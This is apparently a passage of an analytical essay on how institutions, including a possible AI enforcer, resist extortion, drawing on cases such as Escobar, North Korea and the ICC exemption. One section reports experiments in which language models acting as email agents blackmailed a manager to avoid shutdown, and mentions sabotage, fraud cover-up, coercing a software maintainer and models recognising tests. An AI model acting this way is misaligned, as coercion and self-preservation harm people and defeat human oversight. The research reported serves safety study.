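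The United States first wanted a resolution that would in effect have permanently barred the Court from trying peacekeepers from non-member states without the Council's consent, as the American Society of International Law's *Authority of the Security Council to Exempt Peacekeepers from International Criminal Court Proceedings* explains. The United States could have used its veto to block that consent forever. The Council kept the Bosnian mission going with short extensions while governments argued. On 10 July, 39 speakers took part in a public debate, and most worried about the future of peacekeeping, according to the United Nations' *Bosnia Mission Mandate in Question, as Security Council Debates Legal Exposure* (2002).

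Two days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1422 in a three-minute meeting. In the text, reproduced in the United Nations' *Press Release SC/7450* (2002), the Council asked the Court not to start or continue any case against peacekeepers from non-member states for 12 months. The Council also said it intended to renew the request every July for as long as necessary. It relied on an article of the Rome Statute that allows a 12-month delay, but many governments had understood that article to apply to one case at a time.

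Canada, Brazil, New Zealand and South Africa complained in a letter that yearly renewals of the resolution's request would create a perpetual obstacle to the Court. The Institute for War and Peace Reporting described the resolution as a substantial retreat from the original American demand. Both descriptions were reasonable at the time, because the resolution's effect depended on whether the Council would keep renewing the request.

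The Security Council renewed the exemption once, in June 2003, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. When the United States asked again in 2004, photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib had just appeared, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan urged the Council to refuse. The United States couldn't get the nine votes it needed, so it withdrew the proposal and the exemption lapsed.

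After this defeat, the United States withdrew a few of its personnel from two missions but didn't shut down peacekeeping. Perhaps it had been bluffing, or perhaps it was less willing to force a confrontation in 2004 because it wanted the UN's help in Iraq. It also had other ways to get exemptions. It signed agreements with about a hundred governments that promised not to hand Americans over to the Court, and cut military aid to some that refused. At its insistence, the Council added clauses protecting personnel from states outside the Court to later resolutions on Liberia and Sudan.

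No other government seems to have threatened peacekeeping missions to win an exemption from the Court. The Court's membership grew from fewer than 80 states in mid-2002 to more than 120, so the exemption did not lead many members to leave.

### Colombian traffickers and extradition

A treaty signed in 1979 allowed Colombia to send its citizens to the United States for trial. Drug traffickers feared extradition far more than Colombian courts, which they could bribe or frighten. Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cartel, and his allies called themselves "the Extraditables" and said they preferred a tomb in Colombia to a dungeon in the United States. From 1984 they killed a justice minister, judges, a newspaper editor and a leading presidential candidate. They blew up an airliner in 1989 and kidnapped journalists from prominent families in 1990.

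The political scientist Benjamin Lessing calls this "violent lobbying", or violence meant to change the law or government policy. In *Making Peace in Drug Wars* (2017), he distinguishes it from violent corruption, in which traffickers use threats and bribes to stop particular officials from applying the law. A cartel that plants bombs to win an exemption bears the government's retaliation, while every other trafficker benefits from the new law. Violent lobbying therefore makes sense mainly for someone like Escobar, who was near the top of the American list.

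The Colombian state gave way in stages, with some reversals. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the law that approved the extradition treaty, on the ground that a stand-in for the president had signed the law. After the murder of the presidential candidate Luis Carlos Galán in 1989, President Virgilio Barco brought extradition back by decree. His successor, César Gaviria, offered traffickers who surrendered and confessed a trial in Colombia and a shorter sentence. Several accepted, but Escobar held out for a guarantee that a later president couldn't easily take away.

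Pablo Escobar got the exemption he wanted on 19 June 1991, when the assembly writing Colombia's new constitution banned the extradition of Colombians. He surrendered a few hours later. *"Pennies from heaven": Three case studies on civil forfeiture* (2018), an article in a United Nations magazine, describes this as the day Colombia knelt to the traffickers.

Fear probably wasn't the only reason for the vote. Many Colombians had considered extradition an insult to national sovereignty before the bombing began, and traffickers also bribed delegates. The assembly also went further than an exemption by abolishing the rule for everyone. It therefore didn't have to write privileges for Escobar into the constitution, but the change also protected traffickers who had never threatened anybody.

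Escobar moved into a prison built to suit him. He kept running his business from there, had two associates killed there, and walked out in July 1992 when the government tried to transfer him. He then returned to bombing, this time to get good terms for a second surrender. The government refused, and the police killed him in December 1993.

In 1997 Colombia's Congress amended the constitution to allow extradition again, though only for crimes committed after the change. The police had broken up the big cartels of Medellín and Cali by then, and nobody mounted a campaign on Escobar's scale to stop it. *What do you mean Colombia's extradition treaty with the US was never legal?* (Alsema, 2016) reports that Colombia had extradited more than 1,000 alleged traffickers by 2016. *An Addictive War* (2021), by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, reports that cartel bosses with good lawyers now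 see surrender to the Americans as a quick route to freedom.

Lessing thinks governments can reduce this kind of violence by making repression conditional, so that traffickers who attack the state face much harsher treatment than those who only sell drugs. If the state already goes after every trafficker as hard as it can, setting off a bomb adds little to the punishment a trafficker faces. A global enforcer could apply the same principle by punishing a threat far more harshly than the breach it was meant to protect.

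### North Korea and nuclear inspections

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. The inspectors soon suspected that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The agency asked to see two undeclared waste sites, North Korea refused, and in February 1993 the agency's board called for "special inspections". History News Network recounts that North Korea announced on 12 March that it was leaving the treaty.

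North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty when it was trying to avoid an inspection of what it had done as a member, and the inspectors suspected it of hiding plutonium. Although the treaty allows members to leave on three months' notice, these circumstances make the announcement look less like the hard bargaining of a state that declines to join. North Korea's later behaviour was more clearly extortion. In March 1994 a North Korean negotiator said that war would turn Seoul into a sea of fire, and the government declared that it would treat UN sanctions as an act of war. Seoul is close enough to the border for North Korean artillery to reach it, so North Korea could threaten the whole city.

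The inspectors could not offer North Korea anything, but the United States could. In June 1993, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In a joint statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1993), the two governments agreed on principles that included assurances against the threat and use of force. The crisis resumed the next spring, when North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its past plutonium production. American officials considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and restarted talks.

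The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze its small reactor at Yongbyon and stop building two much larger ones. In return, an international consortium would build it two modern reactors, and the United States would supply fuel oil until they were ready, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. North Korea would not have to satisfy the inspectors about its past nuclear activities until builders had completed a "significant portion" of the new reactors. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Agreement*, published six months later, also objected that the United States was easing its trade embargo and moving towards diplomatic relations before North Korea had kept its promises.

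North Korea had won a temporary exemption from full inspection, along with a large payment. But the concession was not obviously a mistake. The treaty allows members to produce plutonium under inspection, so the freeze went beyond what the treaty required. Full inspection would have revealed whether North Korea had hidden enough plutonium for perhaps one or two bombs, while the freeze covered larger reactors that could have produced enough for dozens. Refusing the deal might also have led to a war with Seoul within range of North Korean artillery.

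The deal lasted eight years. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, American and South Korean officials were discussing in early 2002 whether the United States should resume talks with North Korea, and the postponed inspections were at issue. That autumn the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the fuel oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, again announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006, and in 2007 it received fuel oil for shutting down the Yongbyon reactor a second time.

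No other country withdrew from the treaty in the ten years after the Agreed Framework. In 1997, the IAEA's members agreed on stronger inspection powers, partly because of what they had learned in North Korea and Iraq, though each country could decide whether to accept them. So a rule can become stricter for most states while one state escapes it.

### The release of Ovidio Guzmán

On 17 October 2019, about 35 Mexican officers caught Ovidio Guzmán López at a house in Culiacán, the capital of the state of Sinaloa. He was a son of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the imprisoned former head of the Sinaloa Cartel, and the United States wanted him on trafficking charges. Gunmen surrounded the officers, blocked the roads and attacked a housing compound where soldiers' families lived. Mexico News Daily's *Sinaloa Cartel sows terror in Culiacán* reports that 49 inmates who escaped from the local prison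 were still at large the next morning. The government let Guzmán go within hours. At least 14 people died that day.

The gunmen wanted one man's freedom and didn't ask for a change in the law. But he stayed free for more than three years despite an American request for his arrest, so in practice he had an exemption.

The government's account of what had happened changed over time. The security minister, Alfonso Durazo, first described a routine patrol that came under fire, according to InSight Crime. He then told Reuters that officials had released Guzmán to protect lives. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador at first said he had supported a decision by his security cabinet, but months later he said he had personally ordered the release. Mexico News Daily's *AMLO offers new version of story about release of El Chapo's son in Sinaloa* counted this as the third version of the story.

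If cartel leaders believed that last version, they had good reason to expect the same result as long as López Obrador was president. He was still president when soldiers caught Guzmán again in January 2023. According to Small Wars Journal, the cartel repeated its tactics, setting up at least 19 roadblocks and attacking the airport and a military air base. This time the army flew Guzmán to Mexico City, and Mexico extradited him to the United States that September.

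The 2023 operation was better prepared. In 2019 a small team had been stuck in the middle of the city with a prisoner it couldn't move, but this time the army had spent about six months planning and had a way to get him out. Once he was in Mexico City, the gunmen could keep shooting at soldiers in Culiacán, but those soldiers no longer had him to release.

The second arrest left nearly 30 people dead, ten of them soldiers, according to OCCRP's *Violence Erupts after Mexico Arrests the Son of "El Chapo"* (2023). Mexico News Daily reports the government's claim that no civilians were among them. More people died in 2023 than in 2019, but this doesn't show that refusing led to more deaths than conceding, because nobody knows how many would have died in 2019 if the government had tried to hold Guzmán while its 35 officers were surrounded.

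### Blackmail by AI systems in experiments

Nobody has tested how an AI enforcer would handle hostages on this scale. In the closest experiments on AI systems, the AI was the potential extorter. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests in which language models worked as email agents at fictional companies. The Decoder describes one in which the model read company emails showing that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 wrote to him and threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, although nobody had told it to do anything malicious.

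Models from other companies behaved similarly. Fortune (2025) reported the following rates of blackmail:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

The manager is an enforcer on a very small scale, and the model can threaten to reveal his secret to gain an exemption from being shut down. The model also resembles the extorters with almost nothing to lose, since it faces a shutdown whether it stays quiet or makes a threat that fails.

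Anthropic designed an extreme scenario in which harmful behaviour was the only way for the model to avoid replacement or achieve its goal. NDTV notes that the models had only binary options. An agent in a real office could usually complain to someone else or do nothing. The experiments also measured only whether a model would make a threat, not how often a real manager would give in or whether the model would have carried out the threat if he had refused.

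Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which had improved safety training, has resorted to blackmail in this test. But Anthropic had earlier declined to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was in a test. According to a document quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company did not trust the model's behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

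*Teaching Claude why* gives another reason for caution. Training on artificial scenarios similar to the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but the model still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios. Anthropic got better results by training models on the reasons for behaving well. In one comparison, examples of good behaviour alone cut the average misconduct rate across three tests from 22% to 15%, while examples that also included ethical reasoning cut it to 3%.

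The original scenario is now famous, which makes it less useful. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran it on several companies' models, they either refused or gave unfinished answers that seemed to be heading toward a refusal. The paper recommends harder and less public scenarios.

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 35 new scenarios set in ordinary workplaces such as hospitals and law firms. Each gives the model a reason to misbehave, such as a plan to replace it, and an opportunity to do so. Across ten models, the rate of misconduct ranged from 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers removed both the reason and the opportunity, every model's rate fell to about 1% or less. These figures cover many kinds of misconduct, including deception and sabotage, so they aren't rates of blackmail.

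Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other failures in recent models and found some, including secret sabotage of a research project and help covering up a fraud. They warn against using their failure rates to rank models, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and tailored them to particular models. They also mention a real incident in which a volunteer who maintained a piece of free software rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published an article attacking him to coerce him into changing his mind.

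There is less evidence about threats against machines. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) found that threats had a small and uneven effect on AI overseers. When the overseers refused a request, they usually mentioned the threat and said it had no bearing on their decision.

### Comparing the four historical cases

| Extorter | Exemption it wanted | What it threatened | What it got | How the exemption ended |
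|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2002 | Permanent immunity from the ICC for peacekeepers from non-member states | Vetoes of peacekeeping missions | Twelve months of immunity, with one renewal | It lapsed in 2004 |
| Colombian traffickers, 1984–91 | No extradition | More bombings, murders and kidnappings | A ban in the constitution | Congress lifted the ban in 1997 |
| North Korea, 1993–94 | No special inspections | Leaving the treaty, and war | A delay, fuel oil and the promise of two reactors | The deal collapsed in 2002–03 and North Korea built bombs |
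| Gunmen in Culiacán, 2019 | Freedom for Ovidio Guzmán | More attacks on the city and on soldiers' families | His release | The army caught him again in 2023 |

All four extorters later applied pressure again. The United States asked for two renewals, Escobar resumed bombing, North Korea left the treaty a second time, and the cartel attacked Culiacán again. But it is hard to find anyone who copied them. This pattern fits the view in *Selling Schelling Short* that reputation matters most when the same two opponents expect to meet again. It fits less well with models in which a single concession brings demands from everybody.

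The lack of imitators may just mean that few others could make the same threats. Only five countries have a veto on the Security Council, and very few governments suspected of hiding plutonium could also shell a foreign capital. A global enforcer might face many more potential imitators if a doomsday capability became cheap to build.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often extortion works, because each is on the list because a threat succeeded. The list would contain the same four successes whether there had been five such threats or five hundred. Failed threats leave fewer records, since governments often have no reason to mention a demand they privately refused, and extorters who back down have a strong incentive to keep quiet. The failures that are easy to find here, such as Escobar's second campaign and the cartel's attack in 2023, are well known partly because the same people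 had succeeded before.

None of these authorities had overwhelming force everywhere. The Security Council couldn't compel the United States, the IAEA had no soldiers, and Colombia failed for years to catch Escobar. Mexico had a far larger army than the cartel, but in 2019 it had the weaker force in Culiacán. A global enforcer could probably have arrested Escobar in 1984 and taken Guzmán out of Culiacán the first time. Protecting Seoul would have been harder, because the enforcer would have had to disable thousands of guns before they killed a large number of people.

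## How an institution can bind itself not to concede

Mexico's government had strong reasons to release Ovidio Guzmán in 2019, after gunmen trapped its officers and attacked the homes of soldiers' families. An institution that decides what to do in each crisis as it comes will often find that giving in is the less bad choice. If it wants to refuse, it has to bind itself before anyone makes a threat, in a way that holds even when refusing looks like a mistake.

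### One threat and a policy for many

In the earlier example, refusing adds a 5% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 50, while conceding means a loss of 30. An enforcer that will face only one threat should concede. But the number of threats depends on what extorters expect the enforcer to do. Suppose an enforcer faces one threat every ten years if it always refuses, because few extorters bother, and two a year if it always concedes.

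| Policy | Threats per year | Expected loss from each | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0.1 | 50 | 5 |
| Always concede | 2 | 30 | 60 |

Refusing is by far the better policy, although conceding looks better each time a threat arrives. An enforcer that always refuses can expect someone to carry out a threat about once in 200 years, while one that always concedes will grant 400 exemptions in that time.

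These threat rates are invented, but refusing would still do better than conceding with a much smaller difference between them, as long as it reduced the number of threats by more than 40%. It does worse if extorters make threats regardless, perhaps because they don't believe the policy.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time inconsistent if it is the best one to announce in advance but not the best one to follow when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this affects even governments that want only what is good for their citizens. Econlib gives the example of a government that decides not to compensate people for flood losses, so that they won't build houses on flood plains. Once houses are under water, a kind government will want to pay, and people who foresee this will build there anyway. According to the Nobel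 Prize (2018) summary of Kydland and Prescott's work, many decisions about taxes and monetary policy have the same problem.

A global enforcer is worse off than the government in this example because an extorter creates the emergency to get a concession, while people who build on a flood plain don't cause the flood. Choosing kinder or wiser leaders won't help much, since the more they care about the hostages, the more they will want to give in. Kydland and Prescott's remedy was for governments to follow rules instead of picking the best action each time. For an enforcer, this works only if nobody can drop the rule during the crisis.

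### Talking, bargaining and conceding

A non-negotiation commitment is an arrangement, made before any threat, that stops an institution from granting concessions under threat. Despite its name, it can allow some negotiation. An enforcer could refuse to talk to an extorter, talk but never discuss terms, or discuss anything but concede nothing.

Refusing to talk can keep a threat from arriving. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home. He also suggested a perhaps impractical law that would immediately lock up a kidnapping victim's friends and relatives, so that the kidnapper had nobody to ask for money. But the target has to become unreachable before the extorter binds himself to carry out the threat, because missing the message after that doesn't help.

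A global enforcer can hardly avoid threats by being unreachable, because an extorter could broadcast his demands to everyone. Refusing to talk would also waste a chance to stall. If the enforcer expects to find a hidden pathogen within two weeks, it should be glad to keep the extorter talking for that long.

An enforcer can refuse to bargain but still ask for proof that the hostages are alive and explain its published terms of surrender. In 2015 the Obama administration took a similar position on Americans held hostage abroad, saying that its ban on concessions did not stop officials from communicating with the kidnappers. Even without making a deal, the enforcer could quietly postpone an inspection, so its commitment has to cover concessions themselves.

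The enforcer also has to decide what counts as a concession. Letting the illegal reactor from the earlier example run for another six months is a concession if the government is threatening to cut off its own hospitals, but not if the hospitals really depend on the reactor.

In an example of Schelling's, two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one wants to threaten a punitive tariff on something else. It has to wait if the other side's negotiators have no instructions that let them even take notice of other goods. An enforcer could similarly send every request for an exemption to a panel that considers only the technical case. The panel would look at the hospitals' wiring and generators, and would have no authority to consider what the government might do if the panel refused. This would work better for a dispute about a reactor than for one about forty cities, because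 the panel's members would already know about the pathogen from the news.

### Negotiators who have no authority to concede

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, but he sends an agent whose board of directors has authorised only $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. A seller who knows this has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling thought American officials had the same advantage when a law fixed their negotiating position and Congress clearly wouldn't reconvene in time to change it.

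People also protect themselves from robbers by giving up the power to comply. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver could not control the alarm and the lock, and banks put time locks on their vaults. Yale protected its instructors by not letting them change a grade once they had recorded it. An enforcer could likewise give its negotiators no power to grant exemptions, and if the enforcer is a machine, it could lack that power itself.

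The restriction is useless unless the extorter knows about it before he commits himself. If the seller has already sent an agent of his own who can't accept less than $19,000, there is no sale. Similarly, the extorter might already have started a black box that he can't stop, while the enforcer has given up the power to meet his demand. A permanent institution has an advantage because it can publish its restrictions years before anyone builds the box.

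An institution can also appoint someone who minds conceding more than its principals do. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed this for inflation. A government that is always tempted to let prices rise can hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The public then expects lower inflation, and the government gets a better result than it would by following its own preferences.

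Suppose the enforcer's principals value the loss from an exemption at 30, but they give the decision to a delegate who values it at 60. If refusing adds an expected loss of 50, the principals would concede but the delegate would refuse. If the extorter doubles the harm he threatens, the expected loss rises to 100 and the delegate concedes too. A sterner delegate would resist larger threats. But Rogoff didn't want a central banker who cared only about inflation, because such a person would respond too little to unexpected economic shocks. Similarly, a delegate who would never concede anything might let millions of people die rather than excuse a late inspection.

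The principals will also want to replace a stern delegate just when they need him, so he should have a fixed term. It helps if he has a reputation of his own to protect. Schelling observed that a car insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver can, because backing down would hurt the company in all its later cases.

### Automatic responses and public promises

According to Schelling, the best defence against a threat is to carry out the act it is meant to prevent before anyone can make the threat. Police officers used to carry numbered tickets that they couldn't erase. If an officer wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver, the driver could no longer stop the ticket by threatening him. Similarly, an enforcer could disable tanks automatically as soon as they crossed a border, so that the invader would have no decision to influence.

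An automatic response is less effective against an extorter who makes his threat before he invades. He may also look for a way to switch the response off. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone thought he saw an option that the other side had forgotten to give up. For instance, if engineers can pause the enforcer for maintenance, an extorter will demand that they pause it on the day he invades.

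Mild responses are easier to automate than drastic ones. Schelling noted that tanks are poor at holding back rioters, because nobody expects the crew to fire machine guns at people who climb on the tank. The threat of a mild electric shock from the bumper is more believable, and the bumper can work without anyone deciding to use it. Likewise, an enforcer's threat to disable engines automatically would be more believable than a threat to bomb capitals automatically, and mistakes would do much less damage.

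Leaders can also bind themselves by promising in public. The political scientist James Fearon analysed audience costs, the support a leader loses at home by making a public commitment and then backing down. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider whether such costs could help the United States reassure its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to destroy them. They think audience costs would probably not be enough on their own, partly because American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if breaking it seemed to benefit them.

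Voters would probably be even more forgiving towards a leader who broke a promise to an enforcer's other members in order to save the voters' own lives. The people in the forty cities are both hostages and part of the audience. They might blame their leaders later, when the next extorter appeared, but by then the exemption would be in place.

Public promises work better when they are simple. Schelling doubted that a union could commit itself to a wage demand of $2.07½, because nothing makes that number special, whereas it could take a stand on a principle such as profit sharing. "No exemptions under threat" is therefore easier to keep than "no more than three exemptions". But a leader who wants to give way will look for an interpretation that lets him claim he kept his word, and an extorter will help him find one. For example, Russia might ask for a "temporary security zone" in Poland instead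 of an "exemption".

### Amendments and vetoes

In July 1940, with German troops occupying much of the country, the French parliament voted to give Marshal Pétain full powers. France's 1946 constitution prohibited amendments while foreign forces occupied any part of the country's European territory. Brazil's present constitution bans amendments during a state of siege. An enforcer's mandate could similarly bar the principals from amending it while anyone is threatening them.

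If a rule barred amending the mandate under threat, someone would have to decide whether a threat exists, and an extorter could make the threat in private. A government that dislikes an amendment the others are about to pass could abuse the rule by threatening to black out a city unless they pass it, and the rule would then stop them. The principals could also get around the rule by replacing the whole mandate. Colombia banned extradition in 1991 through an assembly that was writing a new constitution, and a limit on amending the old one might not have prevented the ban.

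An institution can delay every amendment by a fixed period, which doesn't require anyone to identify threats. If the delay is a year and the extorter disarms before it ends, the principals can cancel the exemption they voted for, so he will want to keep his weapon ready all year. If the weapon is a black box with a 1% chance of going off each week, it has about a 41% chance of going off before he gets his exemption. This risk gives him less reason to ask for an exemption and the principals less reason to agree. The disadvantage is that honest and urgent amendments would take a year too.

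If an enforcer can't act without its members' consent, an extorter only has to keep one member from agreeing. The United States tried to prevent this in June 1946, when its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and a country that broke the rules would face swift punishment. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

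The Soviet Union rejected this. Most UN members sided with the United States, so the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection there. The Americans would also have kept their bombs until the new controls were working. In December the Commission approved a report along American lines by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet agreement.

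Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat who had overseen an earlier version of the plan, thought that Baruch's provisions on punishment added nothing and would probably ruin any chance of Soviet acceptance. Punishing the Soviet Union would have meant a major war whether or not it had a veto. An enforcer with overwhelming force could punish a great power without such a war, so removing the veto would matter more. But the great powers would still have to give up their vetoes before the enforcer existed, and they might be as unwilling as Stalin's government was.

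### Threats against officials

In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, told 463 mayors to resign or face kidnapping or death. Two months later, two of them were dead and 222 had resigned. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, describe this campaign and model such threats. The title means "silver or lead", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that drug cartels gave Colombian officials.

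In the model, an official who does the group a corrupt favour suffers a cost c, which includes his guilt and the risk of getting caught. The group offers a bribe b and threatens a punishment p. The official agrees if:

- b ≥ c − p

Each unit of threatened punishment therefore reduces the bribe the group must offer by one unit. But some officials will refuse regardless, and the group then has to spend resources punishing them.

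For example, let c be 10, let half of all inspectors be impossible to corrupt, and let the cost of delivering a bribe or a punishment be the square of its size. A group that can only bribe has to offer 10, which costs it 100, so it will approach the inspector only for a favour worth more than 100. A group that can also threaten does best by offering 5 and threatening 5, so it will approach the inspector for any favour worth more than 50. Threats therefore make corruption more common, even though the bribes are smaller.

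Limiting what an official can give away therefore protects him. An inspector who can grant favours worth 80 is a target for the second group. If a new rule limits him to favours worth 40, the group has no reason to bother him. So an enforcer that takes away its inspectors' power to grant exemptions may also make their jobs safer.

In the model, threats also keep talented people out of these jobs, because an official under pressure ends up equally badly off whether he gives in or refuses. Their replacements may enforce the law less well, which makes officials easier to threaten and the job even less attractive. A global enforcer that let extorters frighten its first inspectors could have trouble hiring good ones later.

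An extorter can threaten officials with false charges as well as violence. Dal Bó and colleagues found that immunity from prosecution reduces corruption where courts are ineffective, because it protects honest officials from such charges, but mostly protects corrupt officials where courts work well. An enforcer's inspectors would often work in countries where the extorter controls the courts, so they should probably have immunity there and answer to an independent court elsewhere.

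Even honest officials may give in to threats. In *Capture by Threat*, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003) modelled politicians who would always choose good policies if nobody could harass them, and found that threats still lead them to choose some bad ones. The public can respond by making it harder to pressure politicians and by making office more rewarding. It may also be wise to ignore some damaging stories about a politician's private life, since publishing them is one way to punish a politician who won't cooperate.

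Schelling suggested rotating watchmen, or assigning them in random pairs, so that nobody knows in advance whom to threaten. An enforcer could do the same with its inspectors. An AI enforcer also has the advantage of having no family, though extortionists could still kidnap relatives of the engineers who maintain it.

### Threats against the principals

If no one who works for the enforcer can concede, the extorter may just bargain with someone else. Schelling imagined a buyer who bets $5,000 with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. If the third party refuses, the seller can sell for $16,000, and the third party gets nothing.

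If a machine enforcer has no power to let Russia into Poland, Russia will threaten the enforcer's principals, the governments that can amend its mandate. That puts them in the third party's position. Suppose there are five governments and each has a 50% chance of yielding. The chance that Russia gets its way depends on the voting rule and on whether each government yields independently of the others.

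| Rule | Each decides independently | All yield or refuse together |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree to an exemption | 3% | 50% |
| Three of the five must agree | 50% | 50% |
| Any one of the five can block enforcement | 97% | 50% |

The bottom row describes a system with a veto like the Security Council's, which Baruch wanted to avoid. The top row looks much safer, but that assumes the governments decide independently. They might if Russia threatened a different city in each country. If it instead threatened to release a pathogen that would spread everywhere, all five would face much the same choice and might well decide the same way.

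Adding governments does not solve this problem. With ten governments, the chance of an exemption falls to about 0.1% if they decide independently, but it stays at 50% if they yield together. Even if only two threats in five affected all governments equally, a group of five would grant an exemption about 22% of the time. The rate would probably be higher in practice because the extorter chooses the threat.

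It is more useful to include principals who would not all suffer from the same disaster. A government that had vaccinated its whole population might keep refusing after the other four had given in. The vote could also take place in two stages, with an election in between, so that different people would have to yield each time. But an extorter who is one of the five needs to persuade only four people, which raises his chance from 3% to about 6% even when the others decide independently.

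The principals could also give up all power to amend the mandate. Nobody could then gain anything by threatening them, as long as everyone believed they had given it up.

### What others could verify about an AI enforcer

Patell and Guest distinguish two ways for a country to make a promise believable. It can use costly signals, which show that it is serious or penalize it for breaking its word. Or it can offer what they call a foreclosure guarantee, an arrangement that makes breaking the promise very difficult or impossible. They discuss an American promise not to destroy other countries, but an enforcer's promise not to concede raises many of the same difficulties.

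An institution can send a costly signal by putting assets in escrow that it loses if it breaks its promise. In the running example, the principals do better by 20 if they concede than if they refuse, so they would refuse if conceding meant forfeiting more than 20. But if the extorter threatens ten times as much harm, the forfeit must exceed 470. Patell and Guest worry about a similar problem in their own case, where the gains from dominating the world could exceed any deposit.

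Money that the principals have already spent is even less useful. An enforcer that secretly plans to concede also gains from looking firm, so it would spend the money too. Once spent, the money does not increase what the enforcer would lose by conceding.

Both kinds of signal also depend on the people who send them. Even if the governments that set up the enforcer are sincere, an extorter may expect their successors to be weaker. A foreclosure guarantee would remove this doubt by making the machine itself unable to concede.

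Patell and Guest point out that developers can't yet reliably make AI systems refuse certain kinds of request. Even if a system did refuse them, outsiders would need proof. They would have to check the system they know about and be confident that there isn't another powerful system they don't know about. For an enforcer, they would also have to rule out a secret override that would let the principals grant an exemption. It is hard to prove that a hidden system or override doesn't exist, and looking for a hidden AI system could mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware.

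Inspectors would also have to check the machine more than once. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo some of the training that developers now use to make it refuse requests. If the enforcer helps to design its replacement, the replacement must be bound by the same promise. Patell and Guest warn that a system built to pass on its rules in this way could also lock in bad ones.

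Other governments could test the machine by confronting copies of it with thousands of invented hostage crises and seeing whether it ever gives in. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that people can simulate a program's behaviour in advance by running it many times on different inputs, but they add that researchers haven't yet studied these methods with real strategic agents. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in a real crisis, which was Anthropic's worry about Haiku 4.5 in the blackmail experiments. And an extorter with his own copy could try out threats until he found one that worked, so it would be safer to run the tests in a sealed facility and publish only the results.

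The guarantee doesn't have to be perfect. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an extorter who puts the chance of a refusal at 90% will make a threat only if he could gain more than nine times what he could lose. Partial verification might therefore deter most extorters, though not those with almost nothing to lose.

### Commitments that are too rigid

In 2003, during the American-led invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system. Hammond and colleagues use this case, along with the Soviet Dead Hand system, to warn about rigid and mistaken commitments. A commitment may be believable only if people can't interfere with it, so anyone who wants to look firm has a reason to take people out of the decision. Keeping people in charge doesn't guarantee that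 they will catch a mistake, as the missile case shows.

Hammond and colleagues also describe a possible "commitment race", in which several parties make commitments that can't all be kept. An extorter who learns that the enforcer will soon become unable to concede might wire up his device before the change takes effect, hoping the principals will cancel the change. If they make it anyway, neither side can back down. The enforcer's founders could lower this risk by binding it from its first day, before there is any enforcer to threaten.

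Two recommendations are to keep people involved in high-stakes decisions and to design AI systems that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. An enforcer can't safely follow the second in full, because an extorter works by changing the circumstances. If a clause allowed the enforcer to reconsider when millions of lives were at stake, an extorter would know to threaten millions of people.

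A compromise would be to let human reviewers correct the enforcer's factual mistakes but not grant exemptions in response to threats. They could stop it from disabling a column of army trucks that turned out to be carrying food to flood victims, but not because the column's owner was threatening to release a hidden pathogen. Extorters would start falsely claiming that their military columns were carrying food, and some would threaten the reviewers. But if the reviewers wrongly accepted only one such claim in ten, a refusal would still be likely enough to deter most extorters.

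Such a compromise protects the enforcer only from mistakes about what is happening. It doesn't help when the enforcer has understood the situation correctly, the extorter isn't bluffing, and keeping the commitment will kill a million people. Hammond and colleagues observe that a state which refuses to negotiate with terrorists may sacrifice some lives to build a reputation that saves more lives later. They think this choice is often as much a matter of principle as of weighing the consequences.

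## Whether to refuse when the threatened harm is enormous

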